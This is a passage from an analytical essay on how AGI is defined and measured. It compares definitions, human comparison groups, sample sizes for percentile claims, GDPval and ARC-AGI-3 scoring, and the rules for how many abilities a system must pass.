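The framework's test case is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones examined this claim under five families of AGI definitions and one position that rejects any single threshold.

| Definition and the example scored | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable | Verdict on the claim |
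|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: a composite of common arguments | partial | low | low | low | low | AGI, given a favourable task list |
| Economic: OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undecided without evidence on replacing workers |
| Levels: the Levels of AGI scale | partial | high | high | partial | partial | not yet; "Emerging" |
| Psychometric: *A Definition of AGI* | high | high | partial | high | partial | not AGI |
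| Learning efficiency: the ARC-AGI tests | high | high | partial | high | partial | not AGI |
| No single definition | low | none | none | none | none | declines to give one |

The conflict comes largely from two uses of "well-educated adult". Under the performance definition, a system is AGI if it beats that adult at a good number of separate tasks. *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match the same adult across ten areas of ability, and the models of 2025 were severely weak in one of them, storing long-term memories. A model that beats the adult at translation, coding and history but retains nothing from a conversation the next day could therefore be AGI under the performance definition but not under *A Definition of AGI*.

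Aguilera Briones acknowledges most of the study's limits. One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether other raters would give the same marks. The same person reconstructed both the claim and the performance definition, so it is not surprising that they fit each other. A second grouping of the definitions produced the same conflict, but Aguilera Briones designed that grouping too.

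The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025. The "not AGI" verdict under learning efficiency relied on a competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the test. OpenAI now reports 95.0% for Astra on ARC-AGI-2, though perhaps not under the same conditions, so the table is a poor guide to Astra. The point about the well-educated adult still holds, because the two definitions require different things.

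### Why one failure can outweigh many passes

Walsh can win his bet with one ordinary task that the system reliably fails, because the claim requires the system to match all human cognitive abilities. No number of passes would win the bet for Brockman, since the system might still fail the next task.

More testing reduces the doubt without removing it. A system that fails 1% of the tasks in a field still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300 tasks drawn at random from that field. Similarly, a system that outperforms all 200 programmers in a test may still be worse than some who weren't tested. The one-in-twenty calculation also assumes that somebody has a list of all the field's tasks to draw from. No such list exists for "everything a person can do", so the evaluator can't calculate the equivalent chance.

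The asymmetry depends on the claim, however. Walsh was answering the suggestion that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. If a level requires only most tasks, failing one task doesn't rule a system out unless that task is compulsory. A system that can't follow the rules of a playground game might still do most of the paid work in an accountancy firm. So Astra could meet the charter's definition even if Walsh is right about the eight-year-old.

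A missing test doesn't count as a failed one. If nobody has tested whether Astra can learn a new job over several months, a sceptic can fairly say that this ability is unproven, but not that Astra lacks it. The AGI Society's review makes this distinction, which people on both sides of the argument tend to overlook.

The description of a level has to set a finite list of tasks that is enough to qualify, because otherwise a system could be refused the level but never awarded it. A system that passed every task on the list would have met the description, and a later failure on an unlisted task would be a reason to improve the list.

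### How an open task list moves the bar

If the list of tasks isn't fixed, either side can change it to get the verdict it wants. Suppose a system must pass 80% of the tasks to count as AGI, and it passes 34 of 40, or 85%. An enthusiast drops the six failures as unfair puzzles that nobody would pay to have solved, and reports 100%. A sceptic adds 20 new tasks, of which the system passes five, and reports 39 out of 60, or 65%. Both may be sincere, since some puzzles are pointless and a first list can miss important abilities.

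The ARC-AGI tests are an open example of the sceptical version, in which the standard rises once systems meet it. ARC Prize has produced three generations of tests and is already considering how the next could measure open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. It says the series exists to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, so it has to replace each test once systems pass it, even if that may look like moving the goalposts. This is reasonable for a research programme, but it means that nobody should treat passing any one test as reaching AGI.

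The enthusiast's version is harder to spot, because a company can leave a weak result out of an announcement. Aguilera Briones calls this the main weakness of the performance definition, since the person making the claim also chooses the tasks.

Two of the DAF-AGI criteria suggest a remedy that works even with an imperfect list of tasks. Evaluators fix the list before they see any results, give it a version number, and apply changes only to later tests. The system above would then have passed version 1 with 85%, and might well fail version 2. The two results wouldn't contradict each other, and a reader could look up which tasks changed. Version numbers would also make old and new placements easier to compare on the living benchmark that Morris and colleagues want.

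### What depends on the verdict

Until 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. At first, OpenAI itself had the right to decide this. According to Aguilera Briones, the two companies agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. On 27 February 2026, they said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it remained the same.

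Two months later they changed the terms again. Under the terms OpenAI announced in April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the two statements, inferred from the wording that the AGI clause was dead. Brockman supported this reading in September, when he said, in the report that Siegler quotes, that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". It is still unclear from the public documents whether the panel has anything left to do.

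The change in the contract may explain why Brockman could speak freely. As late as March 2026, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel and affected Microsoft's rights. By September 2026, saying "Welcome to the AGI era" apparently had no contractual effect.

On 29 September, President Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Infobae, the order keeps the existing legal definition for now. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it would seem to include email spam filters. Proposed legal text with a new federal definition is due by 28 November. Governor Gavin Newsom responded with an order telling California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

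Reputation and investment are still at stake in whether a system is called AGI. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds successfully. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and sees no significance in declaring it. If Walsh is right, the term can matter a good deal to OpenAI even if it is marketing.

### Whether precision could end the argument

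People may disagree about AGI because they value different things, in which case better definitions won't help. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts in politics, art and morality "essentially contested". To apply one of these concepts to a thing is both to describe it and to judge it, and competent speakers go on disagreeing even when they have all the facts. Aguilera Briones thinks AGI is at least partly such a concept, without claiming that it meets all of Gallie's conditions, and predicts that new evidence about AI systems won't by itself end the dispute.

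Some of the argument over Astra does fit this account. Johnson objects that the charter's definition favours economic productivity over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. A longer list of occupations wouldn't address her objection, because she questions whether economic value should set the threshold.

But much of it doesn't fit. People can report whether a harness retained a model's reasoning without settling what human life is for. Once ARC Prize had labelled its two scores, someone who preferred the Standard harness and someone who preferred the adapter could agree on every number in the table. They could still disagree about which number matters more, but they would know that this was their disagreement.

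So Gallie's idea is a strong reason to doubt that everybody will accept one definition, but only a weak objection to writing precise descriptions. Several descriptions can coexist, each with a stated purpose. An employer and a safety regulator may have good reasons to want different ones, and each can still check a system against its own.

### Whether to drop the word

Another proposal, from the policy researcher Helen Toner, is to replace the term "AGI" with named milestones. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities already contain something similar. Astra is the first model the company has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which Axios describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI did not need to decide whether Astra was AGI before slowing its release for more safety testing and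 limiting its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

A milestone has the advantage of describing one kind of behaviour, so people can test for it and decide in advance what to do when a system reaches it. Most AI safety work also doesn't need the term "AGI", as Aguilera Briones points out, because researchers can study whether a model deceives people without first deciding how general it is.

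But milestones need the same parameters as levels. "Well-protected systems" could mean a fully updated web browser or a power station's control network, and it is unclear whether one success in 50 attempts would count. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under these rules, so an interested party still certifies the result.

A list of milestones also can't show how broad a system is unless someone specifies how to combine them. An employer choosing a general office assistant wants to know whether one system can handle correspondence, accounts and confused customers, but a different system may have reached each of those milestones. To answer the employer, someone would have to require the same system to reach all three under the same conditions, and that requirement would already be a simple description of a level.

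## Choosing the people a system is compared with

Whoever writes that description for the employer has to decide whose work the assistant must match. "As good as a person" could mean as good as the firm's bookkeeper or as good as a passer-by. Most passers-by couldn't reconcile a month of invoices, which is routine for a bookkeeper, so the writer has to choose the comparison group before choosing the tasks and pass marks.

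### The comparison groups in use

On the Levels of AGI scale, the comparison group changes from unskilled people at level 1 to skilled adults at level 2. A system can improve a great deal without leaving level 1, because it may outperform every unskilled person and still do worse than most skilled adults.

Other researchers compare systems with different groups of people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which contains the puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra set its record, takes its baseline from members of the public. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of office work, uses experienced professionals.

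| Source | People compared with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | adults who have the relevant skill | whether the system reaches the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile |
| Burnell and colleagues | a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education | the system's percentile in each of ten abilities |
| *A Definition of AGI* | a "well-educated adult" | how much of that adult's range the system matches |
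| ARC Prize Foundation | ten members of the public for each game | actions used, against a middling finisher |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | professionals with at least four years' experience | how often other professionals prefer the system's work or call it a tie |
| Genewein and colleagues, for superintelligence only | tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years | whether the system reliably outperforms the whole group |

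Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample because they are studying the full range of human ability. They require the people in it to have some schooling because real work draws on knowledge usually acquired through education. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a system with a single well-educated person, and they explicitly rule out the combined knowledge of all well-educated people. Some educated adults speak Portuguese and others know organic chemistry, but a system doesn't need to do both to match one of them.

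These groups suit different purposes. Someone asking whether AI has the range of a human mind should probably compare it with the general public. An employer cares more about the people who would otherwise do the job.

### One contract, several ranks

Suppose a bakery wants to rent out its ovens at night, and an AI system drafts the contract. Judges who don't know who wrote each draft rank it against drafts by 1,000 adults with at least an upper secondary education. Of these, 950 have never written a contract, 40 have written a few at work without legal training, and 10 are practising lawyers. The system's draft ranks above those of all 950 beginners, 32 of the 40 with some experience, and 3 of the lawyers.

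| Compared with | Drafts beaten | Percentile | Level whose threshold it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 adults | 985 | 98.5 | Expert |
| the 50 who have written contracts before | 35 | 70 | Competent |
| the 10 lawyers | 3 | 30 | none above Emerging |

The draft is the same in every row. Comparing it with the work of all 1,000 adults has the same flaw as the DALL-E 2 rating, because most of those adults lack the skill. But under the skilled-adults rule, it is unclear whether a letting agent who writes two contracts a year counts as skilled, so an evaluator could defend either Competent or Emerging.

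A level description can prevent this with an entry requirement that a recruiter can check, such as "has been paid to draft at least ten commercial contracts in the past two years". The exact number matters less than setting one, because two evaluators who use the same rule will at least recruit from the same group.

Some of the other groups barely fit the task. *A Definition of AGI* covers abilities that well-educated people often have and excludes specialised professional knowledge, so the contract might count only as a sample of clear writing. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps a game only if at least two of the ten people who try it finish. If only the 50 experienced adults could write a usable contract, a random group of ten would include at least two of them about 9% of the time, so the foundation's rule would usually exclude the task as too hard for humans.

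A group of 10,000 lawyers working for ten years would be a poor comparison for a different reason. A good lawyer can probably get the bakery's contract close to as good as it needs to be in an afternoon, so more lawyers and more time would improve it little. A superintelligent system's work on a task like this would look much like a good lawyer's.

### How ARC Prize chose its human baseline

The ARC Prize Foundation recorded 486 people making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They were members of the public without special training who came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games it kept, meaning that for each game, at least two out of ten people completed every level. This is a much weaker claim than saying that an ordinary person could complete all the games.

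The foundation sets the baseline separately from this entry rule. For each level of a game, it ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used, then takes what it calls the upper median, which is third place when four or five people finish. People who didn't finish are left out of the ranking, so the baseline is the sixth-best of the original ten if all of them finish, but the second-best if only two do.

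The choice has a large effect on scores because the foundation squares the ratio of actions. Apart from a cap for unusually efficient play, the formula for a level is

score = (baseline actions / system's actions)²

A system that uses 30 actions scores 100% if the human baseline is also 30 actions. If the baseline comes from a person who needs only 20, the same performance scores (20/30)², or 44%.

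Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says on OpenAI's launch page for Astra that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of game levels, which he describes as effectively human-level performance. He is almost certainly referring to the run with OpenAI's memory features, because a system that beat the baseline that often could not have scored only 62.7%. The result is good evidence that Astra plays these games more efficiently than a typical successful member of the public. It doesn't show how Astra compares with exceptional players, who would matter for the upper levels of AGI.

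The foundation also tracks a harder standard, the fewest actions that any participant needed on each level at the first try. This standard combines the best results of different people, so no single person may have played that well on every level. A description that uses it should call it a composite, since "better than the best human" would suggest a comparison with one real person.

### How many people a percentile takes

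To test whether a system reaches the 90th percentile, an evaluator needs some people in the sample who are better than that. Suppose the evaluator picks *n* people at random from the reference population. Each has a probability *q* of falling at or below the percentile, where *q* is 0.9 for the 90th. The probability that all *n* fall there is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one person lies above it is 1 − qⁿ. For that chance to be at least 95%:

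1 − qⁿ ≥ 0.95

qⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln q

The last step reverses the inequality because ln *q* is negative. For the 90th percentile, the result is 28.4, which rounds up to 29 people.

| Percentile | Level | Smallest sample | Sample needed if the system may lose to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | Competent | 5 | 8 |
| 90th | Expert | 29 | 46 |
| 99th | Exceptional | 299 | 473 |

By the same calculation, a system below the 90th percentile has less than a 5% chance of beating all 29 people, so beating them all is fairly strong evidence that a system is Expert on that task. A rule that allows one defeat needs 46 people for the same confidence. The evaluator must choose the rule before the test, because adding 17 people after a defeat would give a weak system a second chance to pass.

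These numbers are minimums because a sample can contain someone above the bar and still give only a rough idea of where the bar is. A system at the 92nd percentile qualifies as Expert, but it would beat all 29 people only about 9% of the time. A larger sample helps, but the estimate is still imprecise. A system that beats exactly 180 of 200 programmers could plausibly be anywhere from the 85th to the 93rd percentile. One that beats 198 could be anywhere from roughly the 96th to just under the 100th, so even 200 people may be too few to tell Expert from Exceptional.

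The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that each person's result reflects their ability exactly. Volunteers are rarely a random sample of their profession, and a good lawyer can score poorly on a particular day.

Testing the 99th percentile is also expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues use median wages to put the average cost of a professional's work on one GDPval task at $361. Paying 299 people to do one such task would cost about $108,000, and repeating this for one task in each of GDPval's 44 occupations would cost about $4.7 million. These totals exclude grading, and Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages understate what their experienced professionals would charge. Testing the middle levels would cost much less, about $460,000 for the same 44 tasks with 29 people per task.

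### Why nobody can sample "all humans"

For a claim to outperform 100% of humans, *q* is 1, so 1 − qⁿ is zero for every sample size. Slightly weaker claims can be tested, but the samples needed soon become impractically large. An evaluator would need 29,956 people to have a 95% chance of including somebody from the best one in 10,000, and about three million to have the same chance of including somebody from the best one in a million.

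Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best person in their sample on every ability, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The best score depends heavily on whether the sample includes one remarkable person, who would barely change the median. They want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten abilities, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

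Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligent system with a group about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, rather than with an individual. The system must reliably outperform the group on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A single superintelligent system might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing it with a group avoids an argument about whether the copies count as one individual or many.

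The experts may also use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Otherwise, they could in theory spend the first few years building a superintelligence and then hand the task to it.

This definition of superintelligence is clear but impractical to test directly, because nobody will hire 20,000 experts to work for a decade without modern software. An evaluator could get some indirect evidence by giving the system problems that entire fields worked on for years without success before 2010. Solving several would show that the system can outperform a large group on particular problems, but the definition requires it to do so on virtually everything people do.

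### Comparing AI with working professionals

GDPval is an attempt to compare systems with real professionals at a manageable cost. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. Patwardhan and colleagues required the professionals to have at least four years' experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Candidates also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Those selected had an average of 14 years' experience.

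Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared that work with a model's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For the main results, the team ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each answer.

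The graders couldn't always have been blind in practice. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's. In a later *GDPval* poster for the machine learning conference ICLR, the team reported roughly 74% for the top model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

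A system's chance of beating a randomly chosen person, leaving ties aside, is the same as its percentile. GDPval's professionals were not chosen at random, so 84.9% can't be read as the 85th percentile of professionals. If they all came from the better half of their occupations, a system that beat half of them would be at the 75th percentile of the whole occupation, so the win rate could make the system look worse than it is.

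Counting ties as successes has the opposite effect, and so does averaging over tasks. A system would score about 85% if it beat 85% of professionals at every task. It would score the same if it beat all of them on 85% of the tasks and none on the rest, though such uneven performance would be strange in a general system.

Graders also disagree with each other, which adds uncertainty. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave new graders a set of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5. A single grader's preference is therefore weak evidence about one piece of work, though an average over hundreds of comparisons is more dependable.

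By July 2026, OpenAI was instead reporting Elo scores, which come from chess and depend on a player's results against other rated players. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists 1,748 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5 on a variant called GDPval-AA v2. Under the standard Elo formula, Sol would win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, but the scores don't show how often either would beat a professional.

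Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated this kind of change. They saw it as an advantage of their method that stronger models could eventually replace the human baseline, because the test could then keep measuring improvement indefinitely. That is useful for ranking models, but placing a model at Competent or Expert still requires comparing it with people.

### Equal conditions

The result of a comparison also depends on what the testers give the people and the system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has developers report how many people took part, how the developers recruited them, and any feature of recruitment likely to bias the sample. Developers also describe important differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, they explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give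 another point of reference. These disclosures help readers judge how fair the comparison is.

People and systems are rarely given the same amount of time. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, staff asked people to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30. The foundation limits models by actions instead, stopping them on a level after five times the median number of actions people took. In GDPval, the professionals reported taking 404 minutes per task on average, while GPT-5 took about four and a half. Giving GPT-5 the same seven hours would be pointless if it had already finished, and making a lawyer work at GPT-5's speed would mostly measure how fast the lawyer types. A level description can set a deadline that suits the job, such as "by the end of the next working day", and report speed separately.

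Pay affects how hard people try. ARC-AGI-3 participants received $115 to $140 for a session and another $5 for each game they solved. A few rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones to look for easy ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus. The foundation excluded their sessions. This seems fair, since they weren't really attempting the games, but removing weak results also raises the human baseline. Testers should write the exclusion rule before they see the results.

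It is easy to overlook differences in what the people and the system know. The professional who originally did a piece of work may know the client, the office and what went wrong last time. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore put the full context into each request. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. A fair human comparison for the shorter version would use professionals who were also unfamiliar with the job.

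Tools are the hardest condition to equalise, especially when they include AI. In the GDPval tests, OpenAI's models could search the web and run code. Patwardhan and colleagues refer to "unaided experts" when they estimate how much time AI could save, but ordinary office work often involves templates and help from coworkers, and by 2025 it could easily involve a chatbot.

If the bakery's lawyers are allowed to use the system under test, they can submit its draft unchanged and tie with it. The system could then win only when a lawyer made the draft worse. This would be a good way to test whether lawyers can still improve on the system's work, but it wouldn't reliably show whether the system writes better contracts than lawyers do on their own.

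Genewein and colleagues considered defining a system as superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans. They preferred to compare systems with experts from 2010, partly because the other definition could be far harder to meet if people kept improving with AI's help.

For ordinary levels, it seems best to compare the system both with people who use AI and with people who don't, and to name the tools each group had. "Better than 90% of lawyers who had a legal database and no AI" describes the system's own skill. An employer learns more about the available alternatives from "better than 90% of lawyers who used a 2026 AI assistant". A reader who sees only "better than 90% of lawyers" can't tell which comparison the tester made.

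### Scales that need no comparison group

An evaluator could avoid these problems by leaving people out of the measure. The purest example is the Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use to explain a continuous scale of intelligence. It averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle specify, with more weight on simpler tasks. A system's score doesn't change when lawyers get better software, and the scale extends far beyond human level.

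Nobody can calculate this measure, because the list of tasks is infinite and there is no general way to determine exactly how simple each task is. Genewein and colleagues don't apply it literally and still define both AGI and superintelligence by comparison with people.

Absolute standards for a single task are much more practical than comparisons with people. A tester can check whether a contract for an oven names both parties, specifies who pays for a broken thermostat and gives the same notice period throughout. This check doesn't require a sample of lawyers, and the same contract will get the same result next year. Other scales grade how demanding a task is, and they don't require a new group of people for every test either.

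Choosing the pass mark is difficult. The ARC Prize Foundation estimates the fewest actions that somebody who already understood each game would need to complete it. This standard is fixed, but first-time players can't be expected to meet it because they need extra actions to find out how the game works. The foundation needed results from human players to judge how many extra actions were reasonable.

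The two approaches work well together if people's performance determines the pass mark and the description then states that mark as a required result. Suppose a large sample of lawyers drafts the oven contract, and the draft at the 90th percentile omits one of 20 terms that the bakery needs. The level description can then require a draft that "omits no more than one of these 20 terms", and record the date of the sample and the tools the lawyers used. Testers can check later systems against the list without recruiting another sample of lawyers.

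The conversion to a list of terms leaves out whether the contract is clear enough for a baker to follow. The standard will also fall below the 90th percentile as lawyers and their tools improve. Paying for a new sample makes sense if the bakery wants to know whether it still needs a lawyer, but is unnecessary if it only wants to know whether this year's system drafts better contracts than last year's.

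## Choosing the tasks and the share that must be passed

A checklist of 20 terms can set the standard for one oven contract, but a general system's level depends on its performance on "most" cognitive tasks. Whoever writes the description has to replace "most" with a list of things to test and a coverage rule, which states how many items the system must pass and which ones are mandatory. Nobody can list every cognitive task, so researchers tend to list abilities and test each one with a sample of tasks. They assume that a system that reasons well about 40 unfamiliar problems will also reason well about the next one.

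### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues took their list of ten faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. Metacognition includes knowing the limits of your knowledge and noticing your mistakes. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

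Under the protocol, evaluators first test the system on a broad suite of tasks, then have a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

The tasks should be private, and some should isolate a single faculty, because otherwise a low score doesn't show which faculty failed. For instance, a question about medieval history tests memory only if the system can't search the internet. Burnell and colleagues also want each faculty tested in several formats, since an odd format alone can raise or lower scores, and an outside party to audit both the tasks and the results.

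This is still mostly a plan. The published profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. These gaps could distort a task list drawn from existing benchmarks. If 110 of its 200 tasks were about mathematics and coding, because those are easy to mark, a system could pass a majority without being able to do anything else. Counting abilities instead of tasks reduces this risk.

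Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how each weakness affects real work. They regard separate tests on the actual work as essential before anyone deploys a system. An employer who wants an office assistant, and may not care whether it is an AGI, could reasonably skip the ten faculties and list correspondence, accounts and customer complaints. That list would provide little evidence about whether the assistant was an AGI.

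### The ten domains behind GPT-5's 57%

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals. The theory came out of a century of research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together. If people who do well at one kind of puzzle usually do well at another, the two probably draw on a shared ability.

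Hendrycks and his co-authors give each of their ten domains ten points and divide those points among smaller abilities.

| Domain | A typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
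| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around fixed dates and direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
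| Auditory processing | decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy out a passage as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

According to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, GPT-5's gains came mainly from better mathematics, a much larger context window (the amount of material a model can work with at once), and handling images and audio.

The points within a domain can be surprising, as planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a musical beat. Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that other weights could be reasonable. They also describe the tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, so people can grade a system by hand and may reach different totals.

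In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores are a poor guide to newer models. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better in a harness that lets it act as an agent, especially on memory. His prediction depends on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, such as keeping a long transcript in its context window because it can't store memories. They might therefore give no credit for memory kept in a notes file, while Burnell and colleagues, who would test the whole system, might give some.

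The two lists are the same length but differ in content. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed ten points, while Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They make metacognition a full faculty, and its closest equivalent in *A Definition of AGI* is probably the four points for avoiding invented facts. A slow system that can assess its own limits accurately would therefore look better on Google DeepMind's list.

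A shorter list of domains can leave a weakness out of the score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but keeps only five broad domains. It averages the ones it groups as cognitive, which cover quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. That average would not include GPT-5's zero for storing memories.

A test that works well for people may not suit a machine. Morris and colleagues want researchers to check whether tests from psychology measure the same thing in computing systems as in people before using them in an AGI benchmark. Somebody who can repeat a list of digits backwards probably also has the working memory to follow a complicated conversation, but an AI system might repeat the digits correctly and still lose track of who said what.

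### Degrees of generality

On the Levels of AGI scale, a Go-playing program and a car that drives itself through a city are both narrow, although the car does a much wider range of things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the split between narrow and general with five degrees, plus a zero for a system that can't do any task.

| Degree | What the system can do | Their example |
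|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | a Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | none given |
| G.5 | the entire range of human cognitive tasks | none given |

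The extra degrees are useful below the AGI levels, where they separate systems that would otherwise all be called "narrow". They help less higher up, because a system that succeeds in six out of ten domains is at G.4, and so is one that succeeds in nine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also don't specify how well a system must perform to operate "successfully" in a domain. A level description that used G.4 would still need a pass mark for each domain and a rule for the share of domains a system must pass.

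### One profile under four coverage rules

Suppose evaluators test a system on ten abilities and place it at these percentiles of the reference population:

97, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 70, 55, 30

The system does at least as well as an unskilled person on all ten. Its level depends on the coverage rule.

| Coverage rule | What decides the level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority: six of ten must reach the bar | the sixth-highest percentile, 92 | Expert |
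| Nine of ten must reach the bar | the ninth-highest percentile, 55 | Competent |
| The average must reach the bar | 813 / 10 = 81.3 | Competent |
| All ten must reach the bar | the lowest percentile, 30 | Emerging |

The wording of the Levels of AGI scale allows both the simple majority and the nine-of-ten rule, so one evaluator could rate this system Expert under the first rule and another could rate it Competent under the second, and both ratings would be consistent with the text.

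The rules also reward different improvements. With a simple majority, the developer gains nothing by working on the three weakest abilities. If all ten must pass, only the weakest ability is worth improving, and raising it from 30 to 50 would move the system from Emerging to Competent. Any improvement raises the average, but the three weakest abilities would hold it to 85.5 even if the other seven all rose to 100.

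The simple majority rule narrowly gives a rating of Expert here. The abilities at 91 and 92 are so close to the Expert threshold that a different sample of people could put both below it, leaving five abilities at Expert, one short of a majority.

Requiring nine of ten abilities to reach a level's bar allows the tenth to fail completely. A system at the 99th percentile on nine abilities and the 10th on the last would be Exceptional under this rule, but Expert by its average of 90.1. A floor would fix this by also requiring the tenth ability to be no more than one level below that bar. This system would then be only Competent until its weak ability improved, and the original profile would stay at Competent.

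Requiring all ten seems like the safest rule until you apply it to people. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Abilities tend to go together. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, a fairly strong link, the share of people above the median on all ten would be one in 11. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of their sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but most of the people in the sample would not be above the median on all ten themselves. A "Competent" level that requires all ten is therefore much harder to reach than "50th percentile" suggests.

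### When strength may make up for weakness

A job often consists of steps that all have to go right. Suppose an assistant reads a customer's email correctly 99% of the time, finds the right invoice 99% of the time, and notices that the invoice is wrong 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it handles the whole complaint correctly in about 29% of cases:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29

The three rates average 76%, which would badly mislead anyone who put the assistant in charge of complaints. *A Definition of AGI* compares intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, yet it adds the scores for the parts to get its total.

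Other weaknesses matter less because the system can work around them. A slow reader can start earlier, and someone who is bad at mental arithmetic can use a calculator. An average is reasonable when one ability can substitute for another.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average because it treats every weakness as one that other strengths can offset. He proposes a family of averages instead. For *n* scores *s*, each member of the family has the form

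(average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give weak scores more influence. The geometric mean corresponds to *p* = 0 and the harmonic mean to *p* = −1, and as *p* falls further the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the result for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (an earlier version of its total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

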